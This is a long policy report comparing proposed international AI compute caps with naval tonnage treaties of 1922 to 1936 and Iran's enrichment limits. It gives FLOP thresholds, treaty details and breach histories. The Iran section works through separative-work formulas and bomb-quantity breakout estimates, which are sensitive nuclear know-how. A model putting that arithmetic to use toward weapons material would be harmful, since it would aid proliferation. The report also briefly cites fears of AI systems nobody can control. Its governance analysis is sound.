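# Capacity limits in arms and resource agreements as precedents for compute caps

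## What a capacity limit is and what a compute cap would limit

A capacity limit, or cap, is an agreed ceiling on how much of something a party may own, build or produce. States have accepted caps on the tonnage of their warships and on uranium enrichment. Governments and producers have used them to limit oil output, exports of coffee and tin, and the manufacture of gases that destroy the ozone layer. Some researchers now propose a similar cap on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A compute cap between states has only been proposed so far, and the closest thing to evidence about how one might fare is the record of the older limits, some of it decades long.

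Under a capacity limit, each party keeps some of a weapon or resource but accepts a ceiling on its amount, in return for the other parties accepting ceilings on theirs. A ban sets the permitted amount at zero. A limit on use forbids certain purposes without restricting the amount, as when two governments agree that a human must take part in any major military action. An export control is a rule that one state makes for its own exporters, and the foreign buyer has not agreed to anything.

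A compute cap would leave every party with chips and data centers, so warship tonnage limits and oil quotas are closer precedents than bans or export controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" for AI training and names the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement among its models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from having nuclear weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls. None of them rations something that every party continues to hold.

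### The parts of a limit

Any capacity limit needs a unit of account, such as tons, barrels a day or computing operations, and a level. Where the purpose is to keep a party from a weapon or another forbidden result, negotiators can work out the level from breakout time, which is how long a party that decides to break the limit would need to achieve that result. Most limits then divide the total into shares, usually starting from a baseline, which is what each party held or produced at some earlier date. Parties therefore have a reason to dispute or inflate the baseline before they sign.

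The parties also need verification, a way to check that the others keep the limit. Methods range from on-site inspections to national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and sensors. The parties also need a way to respond to a breach and a way to leave the agreement. Treaties usually include a withdrawal clause that sets when a party may leave and how much notice it must give.

Writers on compute have worked on some of these parts much more than others. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts eight proposals for international AI agreements by the measures in them. Only four name a threshold; the other four concentrate on verification and don't specify one. The paper's analysis ends when inspectors detect a violation. It leaves the response, and the question of who would run the regime, to later research.

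### Training, inference and the units of compute

Training is the process that produces an AI model. Chips work through large amounts of data and, step by step, adjust the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behavior. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when someone types a question and chips compute the answer. The same chips can do both jobs, so they are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that inspectors begin by determining which chips are training new models and which are only running existing ones.

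The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The number of FLOP measures the size of a computing job, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures speed. Some authors write these as FLOPs and FLOPS, which are easy to confuse. An H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware with the same performance as one H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and about twice as many in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. A treaty that sets limits in FLOP/s would therefore also have to specify the number format.

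A simple product connects the units:

operations in a run = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running

At 40 percent of their peak speed, a reasonable assumption for a large run, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. A thousand of the same chips would take nine and a half months. A cap on total operations therefore would not limit how fast a developer could perform them, and a developer under a cap on speed could still reach any total by running its chips for longer.

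### Where a cap can fall

Scher and colleagues' main ceiling limits the number of operations in one training run. The ceiling is the same for everybody, so drafters don't have to negotiate shares or a baseline. It is close to a limit on use, because it governs what a party does with its chips and not how many it owns, and this makes it the form least like the historical limits. Nobody can measure a run's total from outside the building, so someone has to monitor the chips or audit the records. The drafters must also define what counts as a run, because developers commonly keep training a finished model to improve it, a stage known as post-training. Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower ceiling for that stage, which Koopmanschap and Barten give as 10²³ FLOP.

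A cap on operations per second at one site applies to equipment, which has a location, a power supply and a price. It would resemble a naval limit on the size of a single ship, which does little to limit the size of the fleet. A party could comply by building many sites just under the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten point to training methods that need little communication between machines, which make it easier to spread one run over hardware in different places.

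A cap on the total stock of chips, or on the number that factories may make, is the form of compute cap closest to fleet tonnage limits and oil quotas. It would bring back disputes over shares and baselines, since a government with few chips today would object to having its share permanently set by current holdings. Koopmanschap and Barten find caps on chip production in only two of the eight proposals they review, those of Al Ramiah and colleagues and of Scher and colleagues, and their table of thresholds gives no figure for chip output. This is a gap, because the precedents are most informative about limits on total stock. Every form of cap also depends on inspectors being able to find and count the chips, which the engineering studies discussed later address.

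Drafters can combine the forms. Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, together outside a monitored facility. The rule is meant to stop owners from keeping capacity they have not declared to the other parties. On the assumptions used above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which Scher and colleagues prohibit a run, but only about 18 days to reach the 10²² FLOP at which a run needs approval. The rule would therefore delay a hidden run at the upper threshold by years, unless somebody linked several small clusters, but would do little to prevent one at the lower threshold.

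### The published numbers

*A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre also state thresholds. The figures below for these two proposals come from Koopmanschap and Barten's table. The last column applies the formula above to 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak.

| Proposal | Ceiling on one training run | Ceiling on speed | Lower tier | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the run ceiling |
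|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | none | monitoring from 10²² FLOP, and of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP (see below) | none | none | 1 month |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | license from 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | license from 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 8 years |

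Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for Scher and colleagues match the original text, but their figure of 10²⁵ FLOP for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less certain. They list it as a strict threshold above which training is forbidden. In their discussion of thresholds, Al Ramiah and colleagues instead cite it as an example from other people's regulatory proposals, where crossing it triggers "higher scrutiny", and they mention 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster in the same way. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the later table may reflect what the team intended, but the earlier wording is weaker than a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP.

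The strictest run ceiling would stop work that developers already do. The loosest is a thousand times higher and would stop only work well beyond that. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Their own ceiling would forbid a new run of either size. A ceiling of 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ would allow both.

A speed of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s equals that of about 10,000 H100s, and 10²⁰ equals that of about 100,000. The effect of these ceilings depends on whether they apply to a building, a linked cluster or a running model, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify. If they apply to a site, the largest lawful site under Miotti's numbers would need eight years to reach the total compute allowed for a run, so the speed limit would constrain developers long before the run limit did. Under Aguirre's numbers, the largest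 site would need less than ten months.

Scher and colleagues say they chose a low number because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. Compute is also a less stable unit than a barrel of oil, because better algorithms and data mean that 10²⁴ FLOP yields a more capable model each year. A limit fixed in FLOP therefore becomes looser over time even if everyone complies. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the figure, using tests of what models can do at a given amount of compute, which in a treaty would mean repeatedly reopening the agreed limit.

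None of the four proposals comes from a government. They describe what their writers would like states to sign, but cannot show that any state would accept the proposed limits or comply with them.

### The case for slowing AI through compute, and the case against

The drafters fear systems that nobody can control. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that developers do not know how to give a superintelligence (an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) goals compatible with human survival, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They want the halt to be international because, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They choose to limit compute because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which inspectors can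 track. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests of a model's dangerous abilities miss the failures nobody thought to test for, whereas regulators can set a FLOP limit before training starts.

A compute cap would have considerable drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues concede many of them: beneficial AI that never gets built, secrets leaked through inspections, losses for industry and financial markets, some openings for authoritarian rule, and the end of the American lead in AI. President Donald Trump talks about the lead. After his September 2026 summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put its advantage over China at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called that advantage the best defense against Chinese models used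 in cyberattacks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

On that view, a cap is a loss for the side that is ahead even if both sides comply. Scher and colleagues would reply that a lead is worth little if the race ends in an AI system that neither side controls. Much of the disagreement is about how likely that outcome is, which no treaty design can settle.

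### What is in force

No agreement between states limits compute. The European Union's AI Act contains a FLOP threshold, but a developer that crosses it takes on extra duties and may keep training. The United States restricts the chips companies may sell to China. According to AsiaOne, Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under license in November 2026, and the Commerce Department had just moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips for rent in overseas data centers. China has not agreed to any ceiling through these export controls.

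In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The official wording quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* sets no ceiling on anything. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng had already chaired a first session in September, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

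The leaders met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. The Chinese state agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on November 28 that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Even full compliance would restrict only how AI is used and would not reduce the number of chips either government owns. 聯合新聞網 also reported that a separate session of the AI dialogue was planned for the 27th. It is unconfirmed whether the delegations met that day or what resulted.

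This agenda is far from including a cap. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told the assembled leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*). SI is his preferred name for AI. Before the summit, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

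## Case history: naval tonnage limits, 1922 to 1936

On February 6, 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the total weight of the battleships and aircraft carriers each could own. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies. All these limits expired on December 31, 1936.

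All five governments already wanted to spend less before they signed the treaty. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), a history published by the US Navy, reports that France and Italy could not afford warships while they repaired war damage. The United States was in recession, and its voters had just rejected President Wilson's agenda, including a plan for more than 50 new first-line ships. Britain had the largest navy but worried about the Americans and the Japanese, who had kept building battleships after the armistice. A single case history cannot show what the five would have built without the treaty.

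### The unit and the ceilings

A warship's weight changes at sea as it burns fuel and uses up stores, so the negotiators had to define which weight to count. The treaty text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), defines "standard displacement" as the weight of the complete ship with its crew, ammunition, stores and drinking water aboard, but without fuel or reserve feed water (spare water for the boilers). It defines a ton as 2,240 pounds.

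According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), the Americans had objected to counting some fraction of a ship's fuel and water toward its treaty weight, known as standard displacement. Counting fuel would have penalized a navy that had to cross the Pacific. Because the treaty left fuel out, a ship could weigh much more at sea than its treaty weight. Military Wiki's fan-edited page *Italian cruiser Gorizia* lists figures that make the ship about 2,600 tons heavier at full load than at standard displacement.

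| Power | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Ceiling on capital ships (tons) | Ceiling on carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

A capital ship was a battleship or battlecruiser. For ships built later, the treaty defined it as any warship other than a carrier that weighed over 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. Many accounts, including Somogyi and Blanton's, round the ceilings to 500,000 tons for the two largest navies and 300,000 for Japan. The American text and the official British print in the foreign ministry's archive (FCDO, 1924) both give 525,000 tons for the two largest navies.

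These ceilings set the size of each fleet after new ships had replaced the old ones. Until then, each power could keep a named list of ships. Britain's 22 ships weighed 580,450 tons, well above its ceiling, and Japan's ten weighed about 301,000, slightly below. The powers argued before agreeing on these lists as the baseline, because Japan insisted on keeping the Mutsu, a new battleship that the first American plan would have scrapped. In compensation, the United States finished two more ships of its West Virginia class and Britain built two new ones. Both countries scrapped older ships as the new ones entered service.

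The treaty also limited the size and guns of individual ships. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. A carrier could weigh up to 27,000 tons, though each power could build two of up to 33,000, and its guns could not exceed 8 inches. Naval Gazing explains that the limit on carrier guns was meant to stop navies from putting a flight deck on a battleship and calling it a carrier. Any other warship could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, and the treaty did not limit how many of these a navy could build.

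### Scrapping, the pause and the Pacific bases

The scrapping rules left little room for interpretation. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force on August 17, 1923, each power had to strip its condemned ships of their guns, turrets, ammunition, torpedo tubes, range-finders and radio, along with either their engines or their conning towers and side armor. Within eighteen months it had to sink the ships, break them up, or convert them for use as targets, and no power could keep more than one target ship at a time. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025), a set of slides from a wargame publisher, puts the total for scrapping at more than 1.6 million tons across the five powers. That figure includes unfinished ships, so it overstates the fighting strength the navies gave up. It is still close to the five powers' combined ceiling of 1,715,000 tons of capital ships.

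Later scrapping followed a timetable. The table for Italy, which ibiblio reproduces, schedules a new 35,000-ton ship to enter service in 1931 and the old Dante Alighieri to be scrapped the same year. Listing ships by name makes compliance easy to check, since a foreign naval officer can find out whether a particular battleship still exists. A draft AI treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It cites the Washington list in its notes. The draft sets the same ceiling on training runs as Scher and colleagues' proposal.

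The powers also agreed not to lay the keel of any new capital ship until November 12, 1931, apart from the two British ships and some replacements that France and Italy could begin in 1927 and 1929. Other articles were meant to prevent evasion. A signatory's shipyards could not build oversized warships for a foreign navy, and no signatory could sell or give away a warship that another navy might use. Owners could not prepare merchant ships for guns in peacetime, except by strengthening the decks for guns of up to 6 inches in caliber. A compute treaty would need similar rules for chips that a party makes for outsiders or rents to them.

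Japan had to accept three tons for every five that the United States and Britain each had. Article XIX made this ratio easier to accept by freezing fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The United States could not strengthen its bases in the Philippines or Guam, though Hawaii was exempt. Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong, but the freeze covered only British possessions east of 110 degrees east, which left Singapore free. Japan accepted the same freeze on Formosa, the Kuriles and several other island groups. Without a well-equipped base in the western Pacific, an American fleet would have to fight far from its repair yards, which improved the odds for a Japanese fleet three-fifths its size. The United States may have given up little, because Congress was unlikely to fund those bases anyway.

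Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, the head of the Japanese delegation, saw another advantage in mutual limits because they would oblige the Americans to shrink their own fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Limiting a richer rival can be worth more to the party with the smaller economy than the ships it gives up. Many in Japan never accepted this reasoning and resented the ratio until the treaty ended.

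### The move to cruisers

Money and design work soon shifted to the ships that the treaty had left uncapped. *Naval Power*, a 1924 newspaper article in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, credited Japan with 11 light cruisers, 24 destroyers and 22 submarines begun, ordered or authorized since January 1922. By the article's tonnage figures, these ships total about 143,000 tons, equal to 45 percent of Japan's ceiling for capital ships. Britain and the United States had laid down no light cruisers in that time. Some of the Japanese building was catching up, since the other two had come out of the First World War with many small warships.

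The treaty's 10,000-ton limit on individual cruisers became a target, because that was the largest ship navies could build in unlimited numbers. Without the treaty, they would have had less reason to settle on that size. *Warships after London*, by the naval historian John Jordan, describes a competition in "treaty cruisers", which weighed the full 10,000 tons and carried several 8-inch guns, and another in long-range submarines. France and Japan used both types to make up for their inferiority in capital ships.

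Carriers gained as well, despite having their own cap. The fleets had nearly filled their battleship allowances but had used little of their carrier allowances, so they put new money into carriers. The treaty also let each power convert two condemned hulls into carriers. The United States converted the Lexington and the Saratoga, and Japan the Akagi and the Kaga. Somogyi and Blanton think these clauses did much to encourage the type of ship that later displaced the battleship. The negotiators had considered the battleship the most important weapon and limited it most tightly, which sped up work on its successor.

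In 1927 Britain, the United States and Japan met in Geneva to cap the smaller ships. France and Italy stayed away. The British wanted many small cruisers to guard their trade routes, while the Americans wanted fewer and larger ones, and the conference broke up without a treaty.

The three tried again in London in 1930 and succeeded. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, a copy of the text on a naval weapons website, sets these totals for the end of 1936:

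| Type | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Sum | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

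The last row and column are calculated from the treaty's figures and show how the negotiators reached a compromise. Japan's navy had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage. It got almost exactly that overall, but only 60 percent in heavy cruisers, the type it cared about most. The United States then promised to delay its last three heavy cruisers, so that until the mid-1930s Japan would have 72 percent of the tonnage the Americans had completed in that class.

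The London treaty also extended the battleship pause to the end of 1936 and listed nine more capital ships for disposal: three American, five British and one Japanese. It closed a gap in the Washington rules, which had not counted ships of 10,000 tons or less as carriers. Japan had begun building a small carrier, the Ryūjō, in 1929. From 1930, a ship designed to carry aircraft counted as a carrier whatever its size.

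France and Italy did not accept the tonnage totals in the 1930 London Naval Treaty, so the three largest naval powers had to consider building by states outside the limits. Under Article 21, which became known as the escalator clause, a party that thought an outsider's new ships endangered it could raise its own tonnage after telling the others how much it would add and why. The others could then add in proportion. If Britain had raised its destroyer ceiling by a tenth, or 15,000 tons, the United States could have added 15,000 tons and Japan 10,550. The clause let a party respond to an outsider without leaving the treaty, though the party alone judged whether it was in danger. A compute cap that left out any state with a chip industry would need a similar clause.

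### More fighting power from the same tonnage

A ceiling in tons limits weight, and designers worked throughout the period to get more out of each ton. For example, a hypothetical cruiser of exactly 10,000 tons might have engines that deliver 100,000 horsepower, a round figure close to the Gorizia's 95,000. If the engines and boilers yield 40 horsepower per ton, they weigh 2,500 tons. Improving the yield to 50 horsepower per ton reduces their weight to 2,000 tons, which frees 500 tons for other uses at the same speed.

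Steel plate an inch thick weighs about 40 pounds per square foot. A belt of armor 300 feet long and 12 feet high, on both sides of the ship, covers 7,200 square feet, so each inch of thickness weighs 288,000 pounds, or about 129 tons. The 500 tons saved would allow almost four more inches of armor. *Atago Class* (1942), a page from an American recognition handbook by the Division of Naval Intelligence, lists belts of 3 to 4 inches on those Japanese cruisers. The added armor would about double the thickness of such a belt, and the ship would still weigh 10,000 tons. Similarly, better algorithms would let a developer train a more capable model under the same FLOP cap.

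The treaty itself loosened its limits by letting signatories add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each capital ship they kept. Across 18 American ships, that comes to up to 54,000 tons, a tenth of the American ceiling and more than the weight of a new battleship.

Japan had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers, so it armed the Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, which put the ships in the lighter category. After the treaties had lapsed, it replaced those guns with ten 8-inch ones. Because a shell's weight rises roughly with the cube of its diameter, the new guns fired about one and a half times as much metal in a salvo. In modern arms control terms, Japan had shortened its breakout time, because it could turn hulls built under one limit into the more tightly limited type by changing the turrets.

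The designers had overloaded the hull. The ships were top-heavy, and firing trials cracked their welds. Repairs made them heavier and wider and slowed them by about two knots.

### Breaches, and how rivals judged each other's ships

Neither treaty provided for inspection or set a penalty for a breach. The parties relied on one another's declarations. Under the Washington rules, each power had to report when it authorized, began and completed a replacement ship, along with the ship's standard displacement, length, beam (width) and draft (depth of the hull below the waterline). The London treaty required similar reports on smaller ships within a month of laying the keel and again within a month of completion.

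A naval architect could use those dimensions to roughly check a ship's tonnage. *Mogami Class* (Division of Naval Intelligence, 1942), the American handbook's page on the Mogami, gives a waterline length of 630 feet, a beam of 59 feet 9 inches and a mean draft of 14 feet 9 inches. A box of that size has a volume of about 555,000 cubic feet. If the hull fills 54 percent of the box, which is plausible for a cruiser, it displaces about 300,000 cubic feet of seawater. At 35 cubic feet to the ton, the ship weighs roughly 8,570 tons, close to the official figure of 8,500.

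The check depends on an accurate measurement of the draft. By the same arithmetic, each extra foot of draft adds at least 580 tons, and a foot is hard to judge from a quay. The Mogami was heavier than Japan admitted. Its design weight was about 9,500 tons, and it displaced over 11,000 on its trials, although a trial weight includes some fuel. When British naval intelligence passed on the official figure in 1935, the Royal Navy's chief ship designer replied that the Japanese were either building in cardboard or lying. The American analysts of 1942 did not believe the official figure either, but their own estimate of 14,000 tons was too high. For the Atago class, which historians also count as overweight, the same handbook listed 9,850 tons without comment.

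Italy cheated as well. Military Wiki gives the Gorizia's standard displacement as about 11,680 tons, 17 percent over the limit for a cruiser. The site is fan-edited and therefore weak evidence, but Somogyi and Blanton also list the Gorizia's class among Italian ships that broke the limits. *Sea Terror*, an October 1934 report in Papers Past, cites The Times' naval correspondent as saying that the new battleships Littorio and Vittorio Veneto would be 35,000 tons each, with 16-inch guns. Italy was entitled to build two ships of that weight, but the finished ships exceeded it and carried 15-inch guns.

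These breaches were modest. If all twelve of Japan's permitted heavy cruisers had been as overweight as the Gorizia, the excess would have come to about 18,000 tons, or half the weight of a battleship. By 1924, Japan had begun, ordered or authorized eight times that tonnage in lawful small warships. Still, a cruiser 17 percent heavier than its rival has an advantage in a fight between the two, and nobody on the other side could prove that the extra weight was there.

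Naval attachés, the officers posted to embassies, supplied much of what was known. In January 1938 the American attaché in Tokyo reported that Japan was building two battleships of well over 35,000 tons and planning a third and perhaps a fourth. His British, German and French colleagues guessed 45,000 tons, according to NavWeaps. The Italian attaché said 46,000 and possibly more, and the Soviet attaché thought the ships would barely pass 35,000. Most of them expected 16-inch guns. The first ship, the Yamato, weighed about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. The treaties no longer bound Japan by then, so the ships were not a breach, but the estimates are a fair test of what outsiders could learn without the right to enter a shipyard. The attachés knew a program was under way and were close on the number of ships, but most underestimated the weight by about a third.

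American officers toured some Japanese naval air stations as guests, but their access got worse over the decade. At one station, Tateyama, their escort talked freely in 1930. In 1933 they got into only one hangar. In 1936 two escorts who had been there less than a month tried to rush them through in twenty minutes. The hosts could restrict access because the visits were a courtesy, and no treaty gave the visitors a right to see anything.

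### Japan's notice and the end of the limits

Article XXIII kept the Washington treaty in force until at least December 31, 1936. Any party could end it on that date or later by giving two years' notice, and one party's notice ended the treaty for all five powers.

Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty on December 29, 1934, two days before the deadline. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito said his government wanted to abolish the ratio system and could not allow the treaty to continue. Japan had asked the other parties to give notice jointly, but none agreed. Saito added that Japan had no intention of enlarging its navy. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) replied for the United States that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security, which did not require equal fleets. He also noted that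 the limits would remain in force until the end of 1936.

The treaty was in force for a little over thirteen years, and Japan gave notice two years before it expired. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) incorrectly puts the notice "at the end of the 24-year period".

The London treaty expired on the same day as the Washington treaty. Its parties had agreed to meet in 1935 to negotiate a successor, but Japan walked out of that conference. Britain, the United States and France signed a second London treaty in 1936, which dropped the limits on each fleet's total tonnage but kept those on individual ships and guns. It lowered the limit for a carrier from 27,000 tons to 23,000, according to the copy at the National Library of New Zealand. The treaty also had an escalator clause, which its parties soon invoked. *Strong Cruisers*, in Papers Past, reports that they sent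 Japan similar notes in February 1938. In its note, Britain warned that it would build larger ships unless Japan disclosed its plans. Japan refused, and that June the three raised the limit for a battleship to 45,000 tons.

### Who gained from the treaty

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, uses this history to argue against any binding AI agreement. R Street says the treaty appeared to work for about a decade, until Japan withdrew in 1934 and began unrestricted construction. By then, it argues, the other navies had planned for years around limits that Japan no longer recognized, so the treaty "favored the party willing to defect". R Street also says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Whether it does is a question for the engineering studies.

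The building record fits this account badly. Japan laid down no battleship while the treaty was in force. It began its first afterward, the Yamato, in November 1937, and Somogyi and Blanton date its first two large carriers free of treaty limits to 1937 and 1938. Britain moved sooner, laying down two battleships on January 1, 1937, the first day it could, and the United States began one that October. The treaty ended for everyone at once, so Japan's exit did not leave the others bound by the old totals. The others did keep limits on the size of each ship, but they had chosen these in 1936, and they loosened the battleship limit within about eighteen months of Japan's release.

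R Street also assumes that the treaty held the others back. That is doubtful for the United States, where money and politics kept building below the ceiling for most of the period. At the end of 1936, the US Navy had three carriers in commission besides the experimental Langley: the Lexington and the Saratoga, at 33,000 tons each, and the Ranger, at about 15,000. Together they used 60 percent of the American carrier allowance, and more were under construction. The United States was also slow to use the room the London totals left it to expand in cruisers and destroyers, and Congress did not authorize a fleet of full treaty size until 1934.

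R Street has a better case on the narrower point that the treaty's rules favored whichever country was most willing to build in the uncapped categories, which in the early 1920s was Japan. Overweight cruisers added slightly to that advantage. Rearmament was also slow after the limits ended. Somogyi and Blanton note that both the American and British navies were slow to produce new carriers, and that the Royal Navy in particular lacked the materials, people and time. The long pause in construction probably contributed, since yards and armor mills lose skilled workers when they have no battleships to build, though the pause affected Japanese yards too.

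By leaving, Japan also freed a richer rival from the limits Katō had valued. In 1938 Congress authorized another carrier, and the US Navy sped up work on the 30,000-ton Essex class, whose ships were too large for the old rules. Japan could not keep up with American yards once the limits were gone.

Naval historians tend to judge the treaty more favorably. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, Jordan's earlier book, *Warships After Washington*, does not treat it as a disaster for any of the five signatories and credits it with a stable ratio among their fleets. Somogyi and Blanton say that scrapping battleships met the politicians' goal of saving money. Finke, who gives mistaken dates, calls the treaty a relative success.

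The three largest navies laid down no battleships for fourteen years, between the two that Britain began at the end of 1922 and the two it began in January 1937. Each navy saved less overall than it did on battleships, because part of the money went into cruisers, submarines and carriers. It is hard to say how much of the restraint came from the treaty. Wilson's building plan was unpopular before the Washington conference, and Harding's government was under pressure to cut military spending, so Congress might have cancelled some of the planned American ships anyway.

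## Case history: limits on uranium enrichment in Iran, 2015 to 2026

On July 14, 2015, Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions in return. Under the deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, could visit Iran's main enrichment site every day. The naval powers, by contrast, had relied on one another's declarations.

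The limits took effect in January 2016. The United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. By November 2026, the inspectors did not know where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was. A single case cannot show whether Iran would have kept to the limits if the United States had stayed in the agreement.

### Enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons use about 90 percent, and the same machines can make both. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call producing the material for a nuclear weapon the most difficult step in building one.

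A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a thin cylinder. The spin pushes the heavier uranium-238 toward the wall and leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one machine adds so little enrichment, operators pipe many together into cascades, as exportcontrols.info's *What is a Gas Centrifuge?* explains. Iran's basic model, the IR-1, has a rotor 1.8 meters long and 10.5 centimeters across, according to an Iranian official cited in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (Glaser 2008). The rotor wall moves at 350 meters a second, or more than 1,000 turns a second.

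Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*, traces the idea to an unpublished 1941 paper by the physicist Paul Dirac. The formula is:

separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste (tails) and feed, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The function V follows from the requirement that a machine have the same rating whatever mixture it works on. In one small step, a centrifuge changes the concentration x by an amount proportional to x(1 − x). The separative work in that step depends on the square of the change multiplied by the second derivative of V. Glaser shows that this second derivative must equal 1/[x(1 − x)]² for the concentration to cancel out. Integrating it twice gives V.

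Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the tails. The uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out, so the plant needs (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kg of feed, and throws away 217 kg. Putting these into the formula gives:

1 × 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 ≈ 193 units

### From a centrifuge limit to a breakout time

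The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a first bomb. Uranium enriched to 90 percent contains that much in about 28 kg, and producing it from natural uranium takes about 5,360 units of separative work. The 2015 agreement let Iran enrich with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. Glaser estimates that this type of centrifuge can do 2 to 3 units a year, but outside analysts generally estimate that the ones Iran ran did closer to 1. At 1 unit each, 5,060 centrifuges would take almost 13 months to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. The roughly 19,000 that Iran had before the agreement would have taken three and a half months.

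A country that already has partly enriched uranium can reach a given enrichment level much faster. The figures in the table are for 5,060 machines with all the feed they need and tails held at 0.3 percent.

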